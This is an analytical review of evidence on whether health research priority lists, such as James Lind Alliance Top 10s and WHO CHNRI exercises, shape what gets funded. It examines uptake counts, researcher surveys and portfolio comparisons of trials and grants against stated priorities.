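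Another reply was that any research is welcome in a neglected field, so a loose match does little harm. That may be right for patients with a rare condition, but it means the count can't be used to judge the list. A more practical suggestion was to involve patients earlier, while researchers are turning the priority into a study. One priority in children's mental health was how parenting styles affect the results of treatment. Funders kept taking it to be about parents' own mental health problems, which researchers had already studied a good deal. Patients or parents could have corrected this, but few partnerships had involved them at that stage. When one partnership offered researchers its original survey responses, nobody asked for them.

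Some interviewees had the opposite worry, that funders might follow the lists too closely. Patients and clinicians ask about what they know. One organiser said that questions about hearing aids had heavily influenced their Top 10, although researchers knew of alternatives in development that patients had never heard of. Another pointed out that a JLA exercise would never produce certain basic science questions, some of which could be key to medical progress.

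None of the charities in the study had decided to fund only JLA priorities, so basic science could still compete. In open calls the priorities were one consideration among several, and one charity asked its lay members to consider them when applications were on the borderline. This limits the risk to basic science, but also the list's influence. If a charity can fund 20 projects and 17 are clear choices, for example, the list can affect three grants at most. One academic organiser wanted to go further and choose a proposal that addressed a Top 10 question over a somewhat higher-scoring one that didn't.

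Another charity lets basic scientists explain how their work is a necessary step towards a priority, even if a treatment is a long way off. This seems reasonable and protects basic science, but it also lets scientists claim a match for almost any project, which makes the count of matching projects less meaningful.

### What funders said they wanted

The World Health Organization (WHO) invited 40 representatives of funding organisations to its 2009 meeting on child deaths, and 16 took part. They ranked the ten ideas on each of the five lists and divided a hypothetical $100 among the ideas. Rudan, who coordinated the meeting, had also developed the CHNRI method.

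An even split would have given each idea $10. The averages ranged from $2.50 to $20.10, and four ideas stood out. They concerned how well community health workers recognise and treat respiratory infections, what stops people from using oral rehydration therapy, how to promote home care practices such as breastfeeding and handwashing, and whether routine home visits help newborns survive. All four are about getting known measures to families, and the participants agreed that the WHO department could start with them.

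Rudan takes the results as evidence that some priorities were much more attractive to funders than others, but the rankings don't support this very well. If people ranked ten ideas at random, each idea's rank would have a standard deviation of about 2.9, and the average of 16 such ranks would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 (2.9 ÷ √16). The averages would centre on 5.5, and among 50 ideas the lowest would typically be around 3.9 and the highest around 7.1. The actual averages ranged from 3.7 to 7.2, which is barely wider.

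The dollar amounts would also vary by chance, especially if some funders put most of their money on one or two ideas. The amounts broadly agreed with the rankings, but the same 16 people gave both. Individual funders may well have had strong preferences, though the meeting is only weak evidence that they shared them. A list that tried to score "attractiveness to funders" might average over organisations that want different things.

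In the discussion the next day, participants agreed that researchers tended to value the standard CHNRI criteria. Funders also wanted clear, specific ideas that were new and good value for money. They cared whether the team was internationally competitive, the work was linked to wider social issues, and it complemented their existing investments. Ministries and international organisations seemed more interested in local research capacity and in whether health services could afford the result, while industrial funders might mainly want patents and products.

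The organisers of a priority-setting exercise can address only some of these factors. They can write more specific questions, for instance, but they can't know which team will apply. Fit with a funder's earlier investments is even harder to address, because it varies between funders and favours topics they already support. Two funders could therefore take the same list seriously and choose almost entirely different items from it.

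The funders were only predicting what their organisations would do, and Rudan doesn't compare their answers with the grants that those organisations later made.

### When the money comes from abroad

The people who set Zambia's national health research priorities depend heavily on foreign donors to pay for the research. *Evaluating health research priority-setting in low-income countries* (Kapiriri, Schuster-Wallace and Chanda-Kapata, 2018) analysed 28 interviews from 2015 and 2016 with people who had taken part in the country's priority-setting exercises or knew about them. Twenty-four felt strongly that priorities tied to outside funding displaced domestic ones. Twelve saw little point in setting priorities without the resources to act on them. Some researchers had turned down money for projects they thought were inappropriate for the country.

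Poor communication was another problem. Ten interviewees said the priorities didn't circulate widely, if at all. One had heard that the health ministry had set some, but didn't know who had taken part and had never received the list. Donors may not deserve all the blame, since they can't follow a list they haven't seen. Most of the blame came from people who apply for or administer the money, as 21 of the 28 interviewees worked for the government or universities and only four worked for donors.

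Written records are more mixed. *Health research priority setting in Zambia* (Chanda-Kapata, Ngosa and colleagues, 2016) reviewed five exercises from 1998 onwards. The first produced a list of broad areas, which its organisers circulated by email and on paper and brought to funders' attention, but nobody evaluated what happened next. Some researchers said money was available only for donors' interests, which were tuberculosis, malaria and HIV. All three were on the list, so anyone measuring uptake would have counted them as successes, although these researchers attributed the funding to donors' interests.

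An exercise in 2010 did better, with funders supporting some of its priorities on malaria, tuberculosis, maternal health and health systems. The health ministry also worked with a programme, funded by the British government's aid department, that evaluated projects selected from the national list. Foreign money therefore sometimes went to national priorities. The two studies share two authors, one of whom worked at the ministry that ran several of the exercises, but their accounts are not uniformly flattering. A 2011 exercise that used the CHNRI method had no follow-up, and Chanda-Kapata and colleagues describe it as externally driven.

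The most recent list Kapiriri and colleagues describe, from 2018, contains nearly 300 priorities, including 66 on malaria and 60 on HIV. A donor that had already decided to fund research on either disease could probably find a matching item without changing its plans. Some interviewees wanted funders to pool their money and spend it on agreed priorities, which would at least force them to choose among the items together.

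## Priorities followed one by one to grants, trials and papers

The interviews by Staley and colleagues explain how people use a Top 10, but they can't show how often a listed question leads to a study. Finding that out requires checking each question for research that followed. The few attempts to do this have produced very different results. An analysis of JLA lists found that 17% of priorities had led to funded research, while a review of newborn health priorities found high or moderate uptake for 19 out of 20 (95%).

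### Grants traced from JLA lists

The lower figure comes from Tatum's dissertation on what makes a JLA priority succeed, *Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research*. Tatum coded 525 priority questions for characteristics such as length, then tested which were associated with success. At about ten questions per list, the sample covers just over 50 partnerships, roughly a third of those that have published a Top 10.

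Tatum sorted the results into two classes. Funded research means a funded study was under way or finished. Translational work includes those studies plus anything else that came of a priority, such as a funded doctorate or a commissioning brief, in which a funder describes research it wants to pay for. Tatum defined this class broadly to capture every outcome. Of the 525 questions, 45% led to translational work and 17% to funded research, so nearly 150 got some response but no funded study. The badly worded call for proposals that nobody could answer would belong in this group.

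On average, a list had 1.67 questions that led to funded research and 4.33 that led to translational work. The Lyme disease list fell well short of the average.

Tatum's summary of the dissertation doesn't give the source of the outcome records or how old each list was when outcomes were recorded, and both could change the 17% a lot. If partnerships reported their own results, they would have left out studies by people they had never met. Recent lists would also lower the figure.

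Questions were more likely to lead to funded research if they ranked nearer the top of a list, named all four PICO elements, or were about evaluating treatments. Priorities that contained a single question were more likely to lead to translational work, but 93% of priorities contained only one, which left about 40 for comparison. Because Tatum tested many traits against two outcomes, one or two of the associations could be due to chance.

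The link with rank is the most direct evidence on whether lists have influence. Nearly every list has both high- and low-ranked items, so the age or subject of a list can't explain why its higher items did better. Organisers may have promoted the top items hardest, as the MS Society did, which would be a real effect of the ranking. But patients and clinicians may also rank highest the questions that researchers already consider most important, and those would have attracted grants whatever their rank.

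The PICO result doesn't establish that organisers should write narrower questions, though that may be good advice. The older partnerships, which covered only treatments, often wrote PICO questions. Those questions have had the longest time to attract funding, and they can be answered by the kind of study that a trial programme funds. Age, subject and wording could each account for the association. Loose matching of studies to priorities seems an unlikely explanation, because it would favour broad questions.

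A partnership that checks its own list can give more detail, though not necessarily about grants. *Reflections on the James Lind Alliance priority setting partnership* (Drury, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviews an exercise on congenital heart disease (heart defects present from birth). The partnership produced two Top 10s in 2022, one for children and unborn babies and one for adults. Its organisers had excluded questions about what causes the defects, to improve the chance of clinical trials within a decade, although people submitted 129 of them. A journal published the lists that December. By the end of August 2024, readers had opened the article 5,913 times and downloaded it 916 times, and it gained 15 citations in its first two years.

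Drury and colleagues suggest that these figures show the priorities already influencing the research agenda, but say it is too early to judge any effect on patients, charities or care. The claim of influence seems too strong, because downloads show only that people read the lists, and they report no grants or trials. However, two years is too short for many trials to have started.

The organisers put more work into follow-through than most. Because heart centres in the UK and Ireland seldom did research together, they wrote a national strategy for addressing the priorities and used it to set up a research network, with a launch workshop planned for May 2025. The British Heart Foundation, the main funder of cardiovascular research in the UK, had declined to join the steering group because the role might look like a conflict of interest, but it later helped to pay for the network.

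Anyone who followed these priorities one at a time would miss the network, because it doesn't belong to any single question. They would probably also miss the clinical guidelines for children that grew out of the tinnitus partnership, unless they used a category as broad as Tatum's translational work. They could also count some research twice, because six questions appear in both heart disease lists. The 20 priorities therefore contain only 14 distinct questions, and one trial that enrolled both children and adults could count towards two priorities.

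### A worldwide search for newborn research

The 95% comes from a list that WHO drew up with the charity Save the Children, using the CHNRI method. The organisers invited about 600 experts to suggest research on newborn health and stillbirth. They received 396 questions from 132 people, merged them into 205, and had 91 people score them. WHO published the leading priorities in 2014. Yoshida, Martines and colleagues gave a fuller account in *Setting research priorities to improve global newborn health and prevent stillbirths* (2016), and promised to monitor funding, calls for proposals and trial registers to see whether research followed. Few organisers make such a promise, and this group later published a follow-up check.

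Gupta, Rao and colleagues (2022), in *Global newborn health research priorities identified in 2014*, looked for completed or ongoing research on each of the top 20 priorities. They searched three literature databases, clinical trial registries and funders' websites, covering July 2014 to May 2022. They counted only studies whose design could adequately address the question, and graded uptake against preset criteria. Eight priorities had high uptake, 11 had moderate uptake and one remained unaddressed.

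The 11 priorities with moderate uptake range from laboratory work to the running of hospitals. They include new tocolytic drugs, which delay or stop premature labour, and perinatal audits, in which staff review deaths around the time of birth to learn from them. Another was to find out whether trained health workers could prevent deaths with a simplified programme for resuscitating babies who don't breathe at birth. The experts had scored this priority highest of all 205, at 90 out of 100, but it hadn't reached high uptake after nearly eight years, so a very high CHNRI score doesn't guarantee high uptake. This single case doesn't overturn Tatum's finding, across 525 JLA questions, that higher-ranked questions did better.

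The unaddressed priority was training community health workers, who typically have much less training than nurses, to treat newborns at home for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A related priority, on simple rules to help the same workers deal with newborn infection, had moderate uptake. The WHO group's first announcement, *Newborn health research priorities beyond 2015* (2014), grouped such topics together as the identification and management of newborn infection in the community. If Gupta and colleagues had graded that broader topic, they would probably have reported some uptake for everything on the list, and their results would not have shown the gap in research on home treatment of sepsis, which matters to families far from a hospital.

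Some of the newborn priorities can be traced to specific grants. Yoshida reports in a doctoral thesis, *Evaluation of the CHNRI Process for Setting Health Research Priorities* (2019), that major funders supported six of them through grants to WHO worth more than $20 million in total. Several concerned kangaroo mother care, in which a mother holds a small baby against her skin for long periods. The Gates Foundation held two meetings to discuss research on it, and the organisers held a proposal-writing workshop and invited donors. Eighteen research institutions in ten countries took part in the resulting studies.

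This looks more like an additional effect than anything Gupta and colleagues could find by searching. The WHO department that ran the exercise also raised the money and coordinated the studies, so it could act on its own list, much like the Australian breast cancer centre in Bryant and colleagues' review. But two of the people managing the exercise were donors and strong advocates for newborn health, and they may have wanted to fund some of this research before anyone scored it. Yoshida says the exercise began without a written plan for follow-up, and regrets that nobody documented how priorities became funded proposals. Such a record might have shown whether the donors' interest came before the scores. Gupta and colleagues graded the uptake of community-initiated kangaroo mother care, one of the six, as only moderate, even with this support.

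Uptake of this list may also have been high because it predicted what the field's busiest researchers would study, even if it didn't influence them. The organisers chose 200 of the people they approached because they had published more than almost anyone else in the field over the previous five years. These researchers were much more likely to respond than the programme experts. Of the 91 people who scored the questions, 53 came from the groups chosen for their publications, and many of the others also described themselves as researchers. Yoshida warns that scorers may favour topics they are already working on.

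Two members of the group that produced the list, Yoshida and Rajiv Bahl, also helped to evaluate it. They had some room for judgement in deciding which designs were adequate and how much research deserved a high grade. Setting the criteria beforehand limits this problem, but an outside team might have set stricter ones. Rudan calls the review a rare attempt to evaluate the effects of the CHNRI method, but says the method's value has to be judged against what would have happened without it. The review couldn't make that comparison. Gupta and colleagues conclude more modestly that adequate research took place on pressing concerns.

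A good grade on most priorities does not mean that they received much money. Nine of the ten highest-ranked priorities concerned how to deliver known treatments to more mothers and babies, but research on this, called implementation research, receives only 3% of newborn research funding, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM).

### Whether the researchers had seen the list

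Asking researchers is one way to tell whether a priority list influenced their work or only predicted it. Yoshida did this for four of WHO's earlier CHNRI exercises, on childhood diarrhoea, childhood pneumonia, newborn infections and deaths from complications during labour. Yoshida searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for research on the top five priorities from each, and read the abstracts to check that they matched. The search covered 2010 to 2014 for the diarrhoea and newborn infection lists, which WHO published in 2009, and 2012 to 2015 for the other two, published in 2011.

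It found 131 papers. Eleven had co-authors who had taken part in the exercises, so Yoshida set those aside and emailed the other 120 papers' first authors to ask whether they had known about the exercise and whether it had influenced them. Of the 57 who replied, nine (16%) said it had some influence on their choice of topic. Five knew about the exercise but said it had made no difference. The remaining 43, or three quarters, hadn't been aware of it when they conceived their studies.

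So most of the papers that a search would count as uptake came from people who hadn't seen the list. The true share of influenced papers could be higher or lower than 16%. If none of the authors who ignored the email had been influenced, the share would be 9 out of 120, or about 8%. If the exercises had influenced all 11 papers that Yoshida set aside, the share among papers with a known answer would be 20 out of 68, or 29%. Respondents may also have given the answer they thought WHO wanted, since Yoshida worked there and coordinated its priority-setting exercises.

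None of the three researchers in Staley and colleagues' study had changed topic. In Yoshida's larger group, nine authors reported some influence on their choice of topic, which suggests that lists do sometimes affect what researchers choose to study. But that influence could be anything from a new idea to a little extra confidence in an old one, and the authors weren't asked whether the study would have gone ahead anyway.

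The dates support the same conclusion as the replies. Yoshida estimates that turning a priority into research usually takes about five years, so a list from 2009 is very unlikely to have led to a paper published in 2010. Many of the 131 papers must therefore describe research that was already under way when the relevant list appeared. A search that started three or four years later would have excluded most of these papers and found more of the studies that the lists could have prompted.

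However, a priority list can influence researchers who don't know about it. If a foundation reads the list and issues a call for proposals, applicants may see only the call. About half of the work by the 14 authors who knew about the exercises had funding from the Gates or Rockefeller foundations, which fits the idea that the lists circulated mainly among a few funders and the people close to them.

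The 2009 meeting at which funders ranked WHO's priorities offers a rough test of this route. Three of the funders' four favourite ideas seem to be among the priorities that Yoshida followed. The search found six papers on barriers to using oral rehydration therapy, one on promoting good care of newborns at home and four on routine home visits, compared with a median of five across all the priorities. If the funders did put extra money into their favourites, it didn't lead to extra papers. But as Yoshida points out, one large trial can cost more and settle more than ten small studies, so the funders may have had an effect that a count of papers would miss.

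Citations make the exercises look much more influential, but the people citing them were mostly not the people doing the research they listed. By June 2018, 248 articles had cited the four exercises or a fifth one on premature birth, or 188 after removing articles by people affiliated with the CHNRI method. Yoshida could check the text of 108 of the 120 papers on the top priorities, and none of them mentioned the exercises.

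Conservation scientists found something similar when they reviewed a priority list of their own. At a workshop in 2008, scientists and practitioners agreed on 100 questions whose answers would do most to protect the world's biodiversity. Jucker, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, found that 229 papers had cited the list by July 2016. The most common reason, in 104 papers, was to support a general statement that conserving biodiversity is important. Another 32 cited it while presenting other priority lists. Only 70, or 31%, cited it to justify research on a topic in the list. Seventy is an upper limit on the number of papers whose topics the list influenced, because some researchers may have planned their studies before citing it, like those in the JLA interviews. If the same share applied to the 15 articles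 citing the congenital heart disease lists, about five would be citing them to justify a topic.

Yoshida and colleagues made a stronger claim in 2016. They wrote that an ongoing evaluation of WHO's first exercises was showing that donors, policy makers and researchers were paying more attention to the priorities. The paper counts in the thesis can't confirm this for researchers, because they include only papers published after each list, and there may have been just as many in the five years before.

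### Why 17% and 95% can both be right

Much of the difference between the two figures could come from how much research it takes to count a priority as taken up. Yoshida's paper counts show how much this matters. The search combined three overlapping priorities into one, leaving 18 items, and found between 1 and 28 papers on each. The share of items with uptake depends on the minimum number of papers:

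| Papers needed to count as uptake | Items that qualify | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 18 | 100% |
| 2 | 17 of 18 | 94% |
| 5 | 11 of 18 | 61% |
| 10 | 4 of 18 | 22% |
| 12 | 3 of 18 | 17% |

The same papers, priorities and years can therefore give either 94% or 17%, depending on how many papers are required. Nobody would seriously insist on 12, but the choice between one and five isn't obvious, and it changes the result by almost 40 percentage points. The result also depends on which kinds of outcome count. With Tatum's two classes, including commissioning briefs and other lesser results raises the JLA figure from 17% to 45%.

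Jucker and colleagues compared the questions with one another instead of setting a fixed minimum. They searched for review articles on each of the 100 questions, reasoning that a topic with reviews has enough research to summarise. They estimated an average of 53 relevant reviews per question. They also asked 222 people to rate the relevance of ten questions each. They counted a question as a knowledge gap if it was in the upper half for relevance but the lower half for number of reviews, and found 21 gaps, several about rivers and lakes.

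The other 79 questions did not necessarily have good uptake. If relevance and the number of reviews were unrelated, about 25 questions would meet the definition by chance. The number would also stay the same if researchers doubled their work on every question, because half would still fall below the median. A relative measure like this helps a field decide where to work next, but it can't show how much of a list researchers have taken up. If the threshold had been one or two reviews, most of the 100 questions would probably have passed.

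Time matters too, but it can't explain the whole difference. Suppose each priority has the same chance every year of getting its first study. Gupta and colleagues' search covered about eight years, and for 95% of priorities to have a study by then, that chance would have to be about 31% a year. At that rate, 17% of the priorities on a list would have a study after only six months. The JLA's lists go back to 2007, and it's hard to believe that the 50 or so in Tatum's sample were that new on average. Either the JLA priorities attracted research more slowly, or the two analyses counted different things.

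One such difference is how broad the questions are. The item with 28 papers in Yoshida's search asked about the main risk factors for severe pneumonia and how to identify children who need hospital treatment. Dozens of research groups could contribute to that without intending to. An item about setting up newborn care corners in district hospitals had three papers. JLA questions also vary in breadth, and the scoliosis question is one of the broad ones. Organisers can get a high uptake rate by writing broad questions, so they shouldn't be compared by their uptake rates.

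Perhaps the most important difference is whose research counts. Gupta and colleagues searched literature and registries worldwide, so any suitable study would count. JLA priorities come from British patients and clinicians, and the organisers are most likely to hear about studies by British teams or by people who contacted them. If Tatum's records came mainly from organisers, they would include only a fraction of the relevant research.

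A simple calculation suggests how large the effect could be. Suppose that studies on a question appear at random, that none of the researchers has heard of the list, and that the average question gets three studies over the period. The chance that a question gets at least one is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%. If the record-keepers hear about only one study in sixteen, the average drops to 0.19 known studies per question, and the share with at least one known study falls to 17%. These numbers were chosen to match the two results, and Gupta and colleagues' grade of moderate may require more than one study. But an average of three is plausible, since Yoshida found an average of seven papers per item in four or five years, mostly by authors who didn't know about the lists.

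A list with 95% uptake may have had less influence than one with 17%. A charity that gets funding for one question no one else would have funded has changed more than a global list of questions that researchers were going to study anyway. Uptake is likely to be highest in busy fields, which have the least need for a list.

Jucker and colleagues found that questions people rated as more relevant tended to have more reviews, but the correlation was only 0.29, so relevance ratings accounted for about 8% of the variation in the number of reviews (on a logarithmic scale). Respondents also gave higher ratings to the topics they knew best. Jucker and colleagues couldn't tell whether researchers work hardest on the most pressing problems or consider problems pressing because they have read a lot about them. The same doubt applies to any list of priorities that a field's own experts produce.

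None of these checks has a comparison group. The newborn exercise scored 205 questions, but Gupta and colleagues searched for research on only 20 of them, so their review can't show whether the questions ranked just below those 20 attracted less research.

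## Comparing whole research portfolios with stated priorities

Tracking priorities one at a time shows whether anyone studied them, but not how much of the field's research addressed them. Ten trials on a priority would be half the research if the field had 20 trials in total, but only 1% if it had 1,000. In a portfolio comparison, evaluators gather all the trials, papers or grants in a field over some period, or a random sample of them, and sort both these and the priorities into the same categories. They then compare each category's share of the research with its share of the priorities.

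This comparison measures alignment, which can be summarized as the share of research that would have to change category to match the proportions in the priorities. If 60% of priorities are about exercise and 40% about drugs, while 20% of trials test exercise and 80% test drugs, then 40% of trials would have to change category. Evaluators don't usually calculate this figure, but readers can work it out from their tables.

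### Which treatments researchers study

The best-known comparison, *Relation between agendas of the research community and the research consumer* (Tallon, Chard and Dieppe, 2000), helped to bring about the JLA. The researchers searched for published and unpublished studies of treatments for osteoarthritis of the knee and found that 59% (550) were about drugs and 26% (238) about surgery. They then ran focus groups and a postal survey of people who use such research. Of 67 respondents, 24 (36%) gave knee replacement the highest priority and 14 (21%) chose education and advice.

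Drugs and surgery account for 85% of the studies, which leaves about 15% for all other treatments. More than 15% of respondents ranked education and advice first, even though it was only one of those other treatments. The case for more research on surgery is weaker because, with 67 respondents, the true share who would rank knee replacement first could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly half. Someone who ranks knee replacement first may also still want most trials to be about other things.

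Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015), in *Patients', clinicians' and the research communities' priorities for treatment research*, checked whether the JLA's own lists showed the same pattern. They took 149 priorities from the first 14 partnerships, which mentioned 126 treatments. For comparison, they drew random samples of 879 non-commercial and 803 commercial trials from a WHO platform that pools trial registries. All the trials recruited patients in the UK. The original table had a wrong count for non-commercial trials in the last row, which the paper's erratum corrected from 307 to 340:

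| Type of treatment | JLA priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biologicals | 18% (23) | 37% (397) | 86% (689) |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23% (29) | 31% (332) | 11% (89) |
| Education, psychological and physical therapies, exercise, diet, services, and mixed or other treatments | 59% (74) | 32% (340) | 3% (20) |

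About 27% of the treatments in non-commercial trials and about 68% of those in commercial trials would have to change category for each category's share to match its share in the JLA's lists.

These figures show how far apart trials and priorities were at about the time the partnerships wrote their lists. They don't show whether the lists had any effect, because the lists and the trials come from overlapping years. Researchers registered the trials between 2003 and 2012, and the 14 partnerships finished between 2007 and 2013. Crowe and colleagues say that nobody could expect research from the same years to reflect the lists.

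The gap with non-commercial trials may also be smaller than it looks. The last row includes priorities that mentioned more than two treatments, which counted as "mixed or complex", and priorities that named no particular treatment, which counted as "other". One priority in that row asked which treatments could reduce weight gain in schizophrenia, which a drug trial could help to answer. Trials are presumably less likely to count as "other", because a trial has to test something specific. If 24 of the 74 treatments in the last row belonged with the drugs, the JLA's drug share would equal that of the non-commercial trials.

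The trials also covered all diseases, while the priorities came from 14 conditions, including tinnitus, pressure ulcers, balance problems and cleft lip and palate. Only one of the 14 was a cancer. Drugs probably matter less for several of these conditions than for the diseases that attract most trials, so part of the gap may reflect which conditions had a partnership. Tallon and colleagues avoided this problem by studying one disease.

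Registries may undercount research on other treatments too. *(Mis)alliances in treatment research priorities*, a commentary from the National Elf Service, suggests that a database of NIHR-funded studies might have included more of this research, as well as studies that weren't trials.

These problems can't fully explain the gap with commercial trials, but that gap is the least surprising. Companies pay for trials of products they hope to sell, and a Top 10 is unlikely to persuade them to test treatments such as breathing exercises. Crowe and colleagues infer from the commercial figure of 3% in the last row that few company trials compared a drug with an alternative such as psychological therapy, a comparison that patients choosing between the two would want.

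Public and charitable funders have more freedom, so their 37% is the fairer test. Crowe and colleagues suggest that even these funders might favour drugs because drug trials are usually easier to design and interpret than trials of physical therapies or services, and because some questions that matter to patients may never occur to researchers.

They also describe an earlier comparison of British trials funded between 1980 and 2002. The Medical Research Council and the medical charities relied mostly on researcher-led funding, and their trials were mainly about drugs, cancer and heart disease. The health departments and the National Health Service mostly commissioned their trials, which covered many more treatments and diseases. This suggests that the mix of research depends partly on who chooses the research questions, though the two groups of funders also had different responsibilities.

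### Matching studies to individual questions

Broad categories can make research look closer to the stated priorities than it is. For example, a trial of an exercise programme adds to the share of research on exercise even if none of the priority questions were about that programme. Some evaluators have therefore matched each study to the specific questions on a priority list.

Jun, Manns and colleagues (2015) made this comparison for people on or close to needing dialysis, which does the work of failed kidneys, in *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient priorities*. Canadian patients, carers and clinicians had already used the JLA method to agree on a Top 10. The researchers searched for clinical research from 2010 to 2013 in 15 leading journals, in trial registries, and on the websites of government and kidney research funders in four countries.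 Two reviewers sorted the studies separately and mostly agreed.

They found that 17% of 1,116 papers, 23% of 315 registered trials and 21% of 70 funded studies addressed a Top 10 question. The share of funding that went to these questions ranged from 21% in the United States to 33% in Australia, where the figure was based on only nine studies. They matched studies to questions strictly. For example, a study of the link between heart disease and mental functioning in dialysis patients didn't count, even though heart health was on the list.

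As with the JLA lists, this comparison measures a mismatch, not a failure to respond. All the research in it predates *Setting research priorities for patients on or nearing dialysis*, the paper that announced the Top 10 in May 2014.

Commercial sponsors can't explain much of this gap. All 70 funded studies had public or charitable money, yet about four in five fell outside the Top 10. Of the registered trials, 79% also had public or charitable money.

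It's less obvious that one in five is too low. If dialysis research had 50 worthwhile questions and researchers divided their studies evenly among them, any ten questions would get 20% of the studies. Researchers would be ignoring the patients' ranking, but each of the patients' ten questions would get as many studies as each of the other 40. Jun and colleagues don't say what share they would consider high enough, and they say they don't want all research to follow patients' priorities.

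The stronger finding is that the matching studies were spread unevenly. Heart health had the most, while four priorities had almost none: itching, access to transplants, the effects of dietary restrictions, and the psychological and social impact of kidney failure. Some papers on transplants or psychological effects may have appeared in journals outside the search. But none of the 70 funded studies addressed any of the four, and the search of funders' websites didn't depend on journals. A list of four neglected questions is more useful to a funder who wants to act than an overall percentage.

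The share of research that addresses priorities can be much lower than the share of priorities that receive some research. *Mapping the gap* (2025) examined 60 papers on emergency care in South Africa's Western Cape and found that 24% addressed the region's agreed priorities. Yet 21 of the 26 priority questions had at least one paper that addressed them directly or indirectly. Checks that follow priorities one by one measure the share of priorities that receive research, which is one more reason their results can look so much better than those of portfolio comparisons.

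More recently, Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance...*, mapped British grants against the JLA's list for children's cancer and concluded that funding and priorities were substantially misaligned. Researchers in several fields and countries have now reached similar conclusions. But they probably choose to make these comparisons where they already suspect a problem, so the published results may overstate how common large mismatches are.

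### Counting projects and counting money

Counting studies ignores how much each one costs. A very large portfolio comparison, on COVID-19, shows how much this can matter.

In February 2020, WHO and GloPID-R, an international network of research funders, brought together more than 400 experts to identify research priorities for COVID-19. WHO published the results in March as a roadmap with nine broad areas and 44 sub-priorities. GloPID-R then helped to build a database of funded projects. *A living mapping review for COVID-19 funded research projects* (Bucher, Antonio and colleagues, 2023) gives the final update. By October 2022 the database held 20,006 projects from 351 funders, worth at least $7.4 billion. The real total is higher, because amounts were available for only 62% of the projects.

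Vaccine development received the most money of the nine areas, $2.2 billion or about 30% of the known funding, but ranked seventh by number of projects, with 755 or under 4% of the total. The average vaccine project received $3.6 million, compared with $217,000 for the average social science project. Counting only projects could therefore suggest that funders had neglected vaccines.

Two areas had relatively few projects and little funding. Research on animals and the environment, including where the virus came from, had 143 projects worth $42 million, and research ethics had 302 worth $60 million. Bucher and colleagues consider the first a real gap. They are less sure about ethics, because WHO did some of that work itself and many other projects also dealt with ethical questions. They also acknowledge that the portfolio alone can't show how much money any area should have received.

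Unlike the JLA and dialysis lists, the roadmap appeared before most of the funding, so it could have influenced what was funded. Bucher and colleagues conclude that most of the research aligned well with the roadmap's broad areas. Antonio, Alobo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons learnt from developing and applying research priorities during the COVID-19 pandemic*, go further, describing the roadmap as instrumental in setting the research agenda. But their paper presents the reflections of GloPID-R, which helped to produce the roadmap, and doesn't compare the funding with what funders would have done otherwise. Funders would surely have paid for vaccines, treatments and tests in a pandemic even without a roadmap.

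How well funding appears to match priorities also depends on the level of detail. About 30% of the projects fitted a broad area but none of its sub-priorities, and in the social sciences the share was more than two-thirds. Even in vaccine development, 60 projects worth $1.0 billion had no matching sub-priority, because the roadmap mentioned only vaccines in multi-country trials. It would be odd to call that money misaligned, since the experts wrote their list within weeks of learning they needed one and couldn't anticipate everything that would turn out to be useful.

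A larger successor database has the same difficulty. Furst, Antonio and colleagues (2026), in *Living mapping review of global research funding for high-risk pathogens*, cover 28,176 awards worth at least $25.9 billion. They say funding has generally aligned with the priority research areas, and report that 95% of awards fitted at least one of the twelve areas. But areas as broad as "epidemiological studies" would fit most research on infectious disease, whatever its funders intended.

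Money is also hard to divide between categories because funders seldom publish how much of an award covering several pathogens goes to each. Furst and colleagues therefore give a range. The low figure includes only awards devoted entirely to that category, and the high figure includes every award that covers it. For pathogens that scientists haven't yet identified, the range runs from $1.1 billion to almost $1.8 billion. Two evaluators could therefore correctly report very different shares from the same awards.

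If a list doesn't say how much each area should get, evaluators can ask. Fun, Sararaks and colleagues (2019), in *Research funding impact and priority setting*, examined 67 projects on access to healthcare and its quality, which Malaysia's National Institutes of Health had funded under the national plan for 2011 to 2015. In November 2016 they asked people who fund, conduct or use such research how they would divide the money among five domains, and 144 answered:

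| Domain | Projects | Actual share of money | Share stakeholders expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service delivery | 29 | 33.5% | 25.7% |
| Health economics | 16 | 31.8% | 19.8% |
| Health workforce | 15 | 10.8% | 18.6% |
| Governance | 4 | 19.2% | 18.4% |
| Information and technology | 3 | 4.6% | 17.4% |

About a fifth of the money would have to move for the two columns of shares to match. Counting projects would again have been misleading, because four projects on governance received more money than 15 on the health workforce.

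The funder couldn't have followed these preferences, because they were collected after it awarded the money. Fun and colleagues think service delivery and health economics received the most because a 2011 priority-setting exercise had named many priorities in those two domains. The grants could therefore fit the 2011 priorities well but fit the views people expressed in 2016 poorly.

The expected shares are also close to an equal split, which would give each domain 20%. Four of the five averages are within three points of that. Some respondents may have had no strong view and divided the money roughly equally, and others may have had strong views that cancelled out. Either would pull the averages towards 20%, so the 17.4% for information and technology doesn't necessarily mean people wanted almost four times as much spent on it. Fun and colleagues also mention a shortage of skills in that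 domain, which would make it hard to spend the extra money well.

### How much research a priority should get

Most priority lists rank topics without saying how much money each should get. Evaluators who compare shares of funding therefore have to assume a target, and they usually assume that every item deserves the same amount. But a question about how to explain dialysis options to patients might need one modest study, while a question about which type of dialysis keeps people alive longest might need several large trials. A funder who gave both the same amount would probably waste money on the first and fail to answer the second.

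Past research is an especially poor guide to what should come next. Suppose ten good trials settle whether a drug works. A JLA partnership would then drop the question at its evidence check, and its Top 10 might contain no drug questions. An evaluator would find ten drug trials and no drug priorities, and report a mismatch, even if patients had wanted every trial. This could explain some of the gap in knee osteoarthritis, where there were already 550 drug studies. It can't explain the gap if drug studies kept appearing after their questions had been answered, but comparing shares doesn't distinguish the two cases.

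A funder also needs to take account of what others pay for. Chinnery, Bashevoy and colleagues (2018), in *National Institute for Health Research (NIHR) Health Technology Assessment (HTA) Programme research funding*, compared the NIHR programme's spending of almost £400 million with the UK burden of each type of disease, measured in years of healthy life lost. Spending matched burden fairly well, with burden accounting for 61% of the variation in spending. Cancer caused 19% of the burden but received only 12% of the money. Large charities already fund a lot of cancer research, so Chinnery and colleagues don't see this gap as neglect, and they advise funders against matching spending directly to burden.

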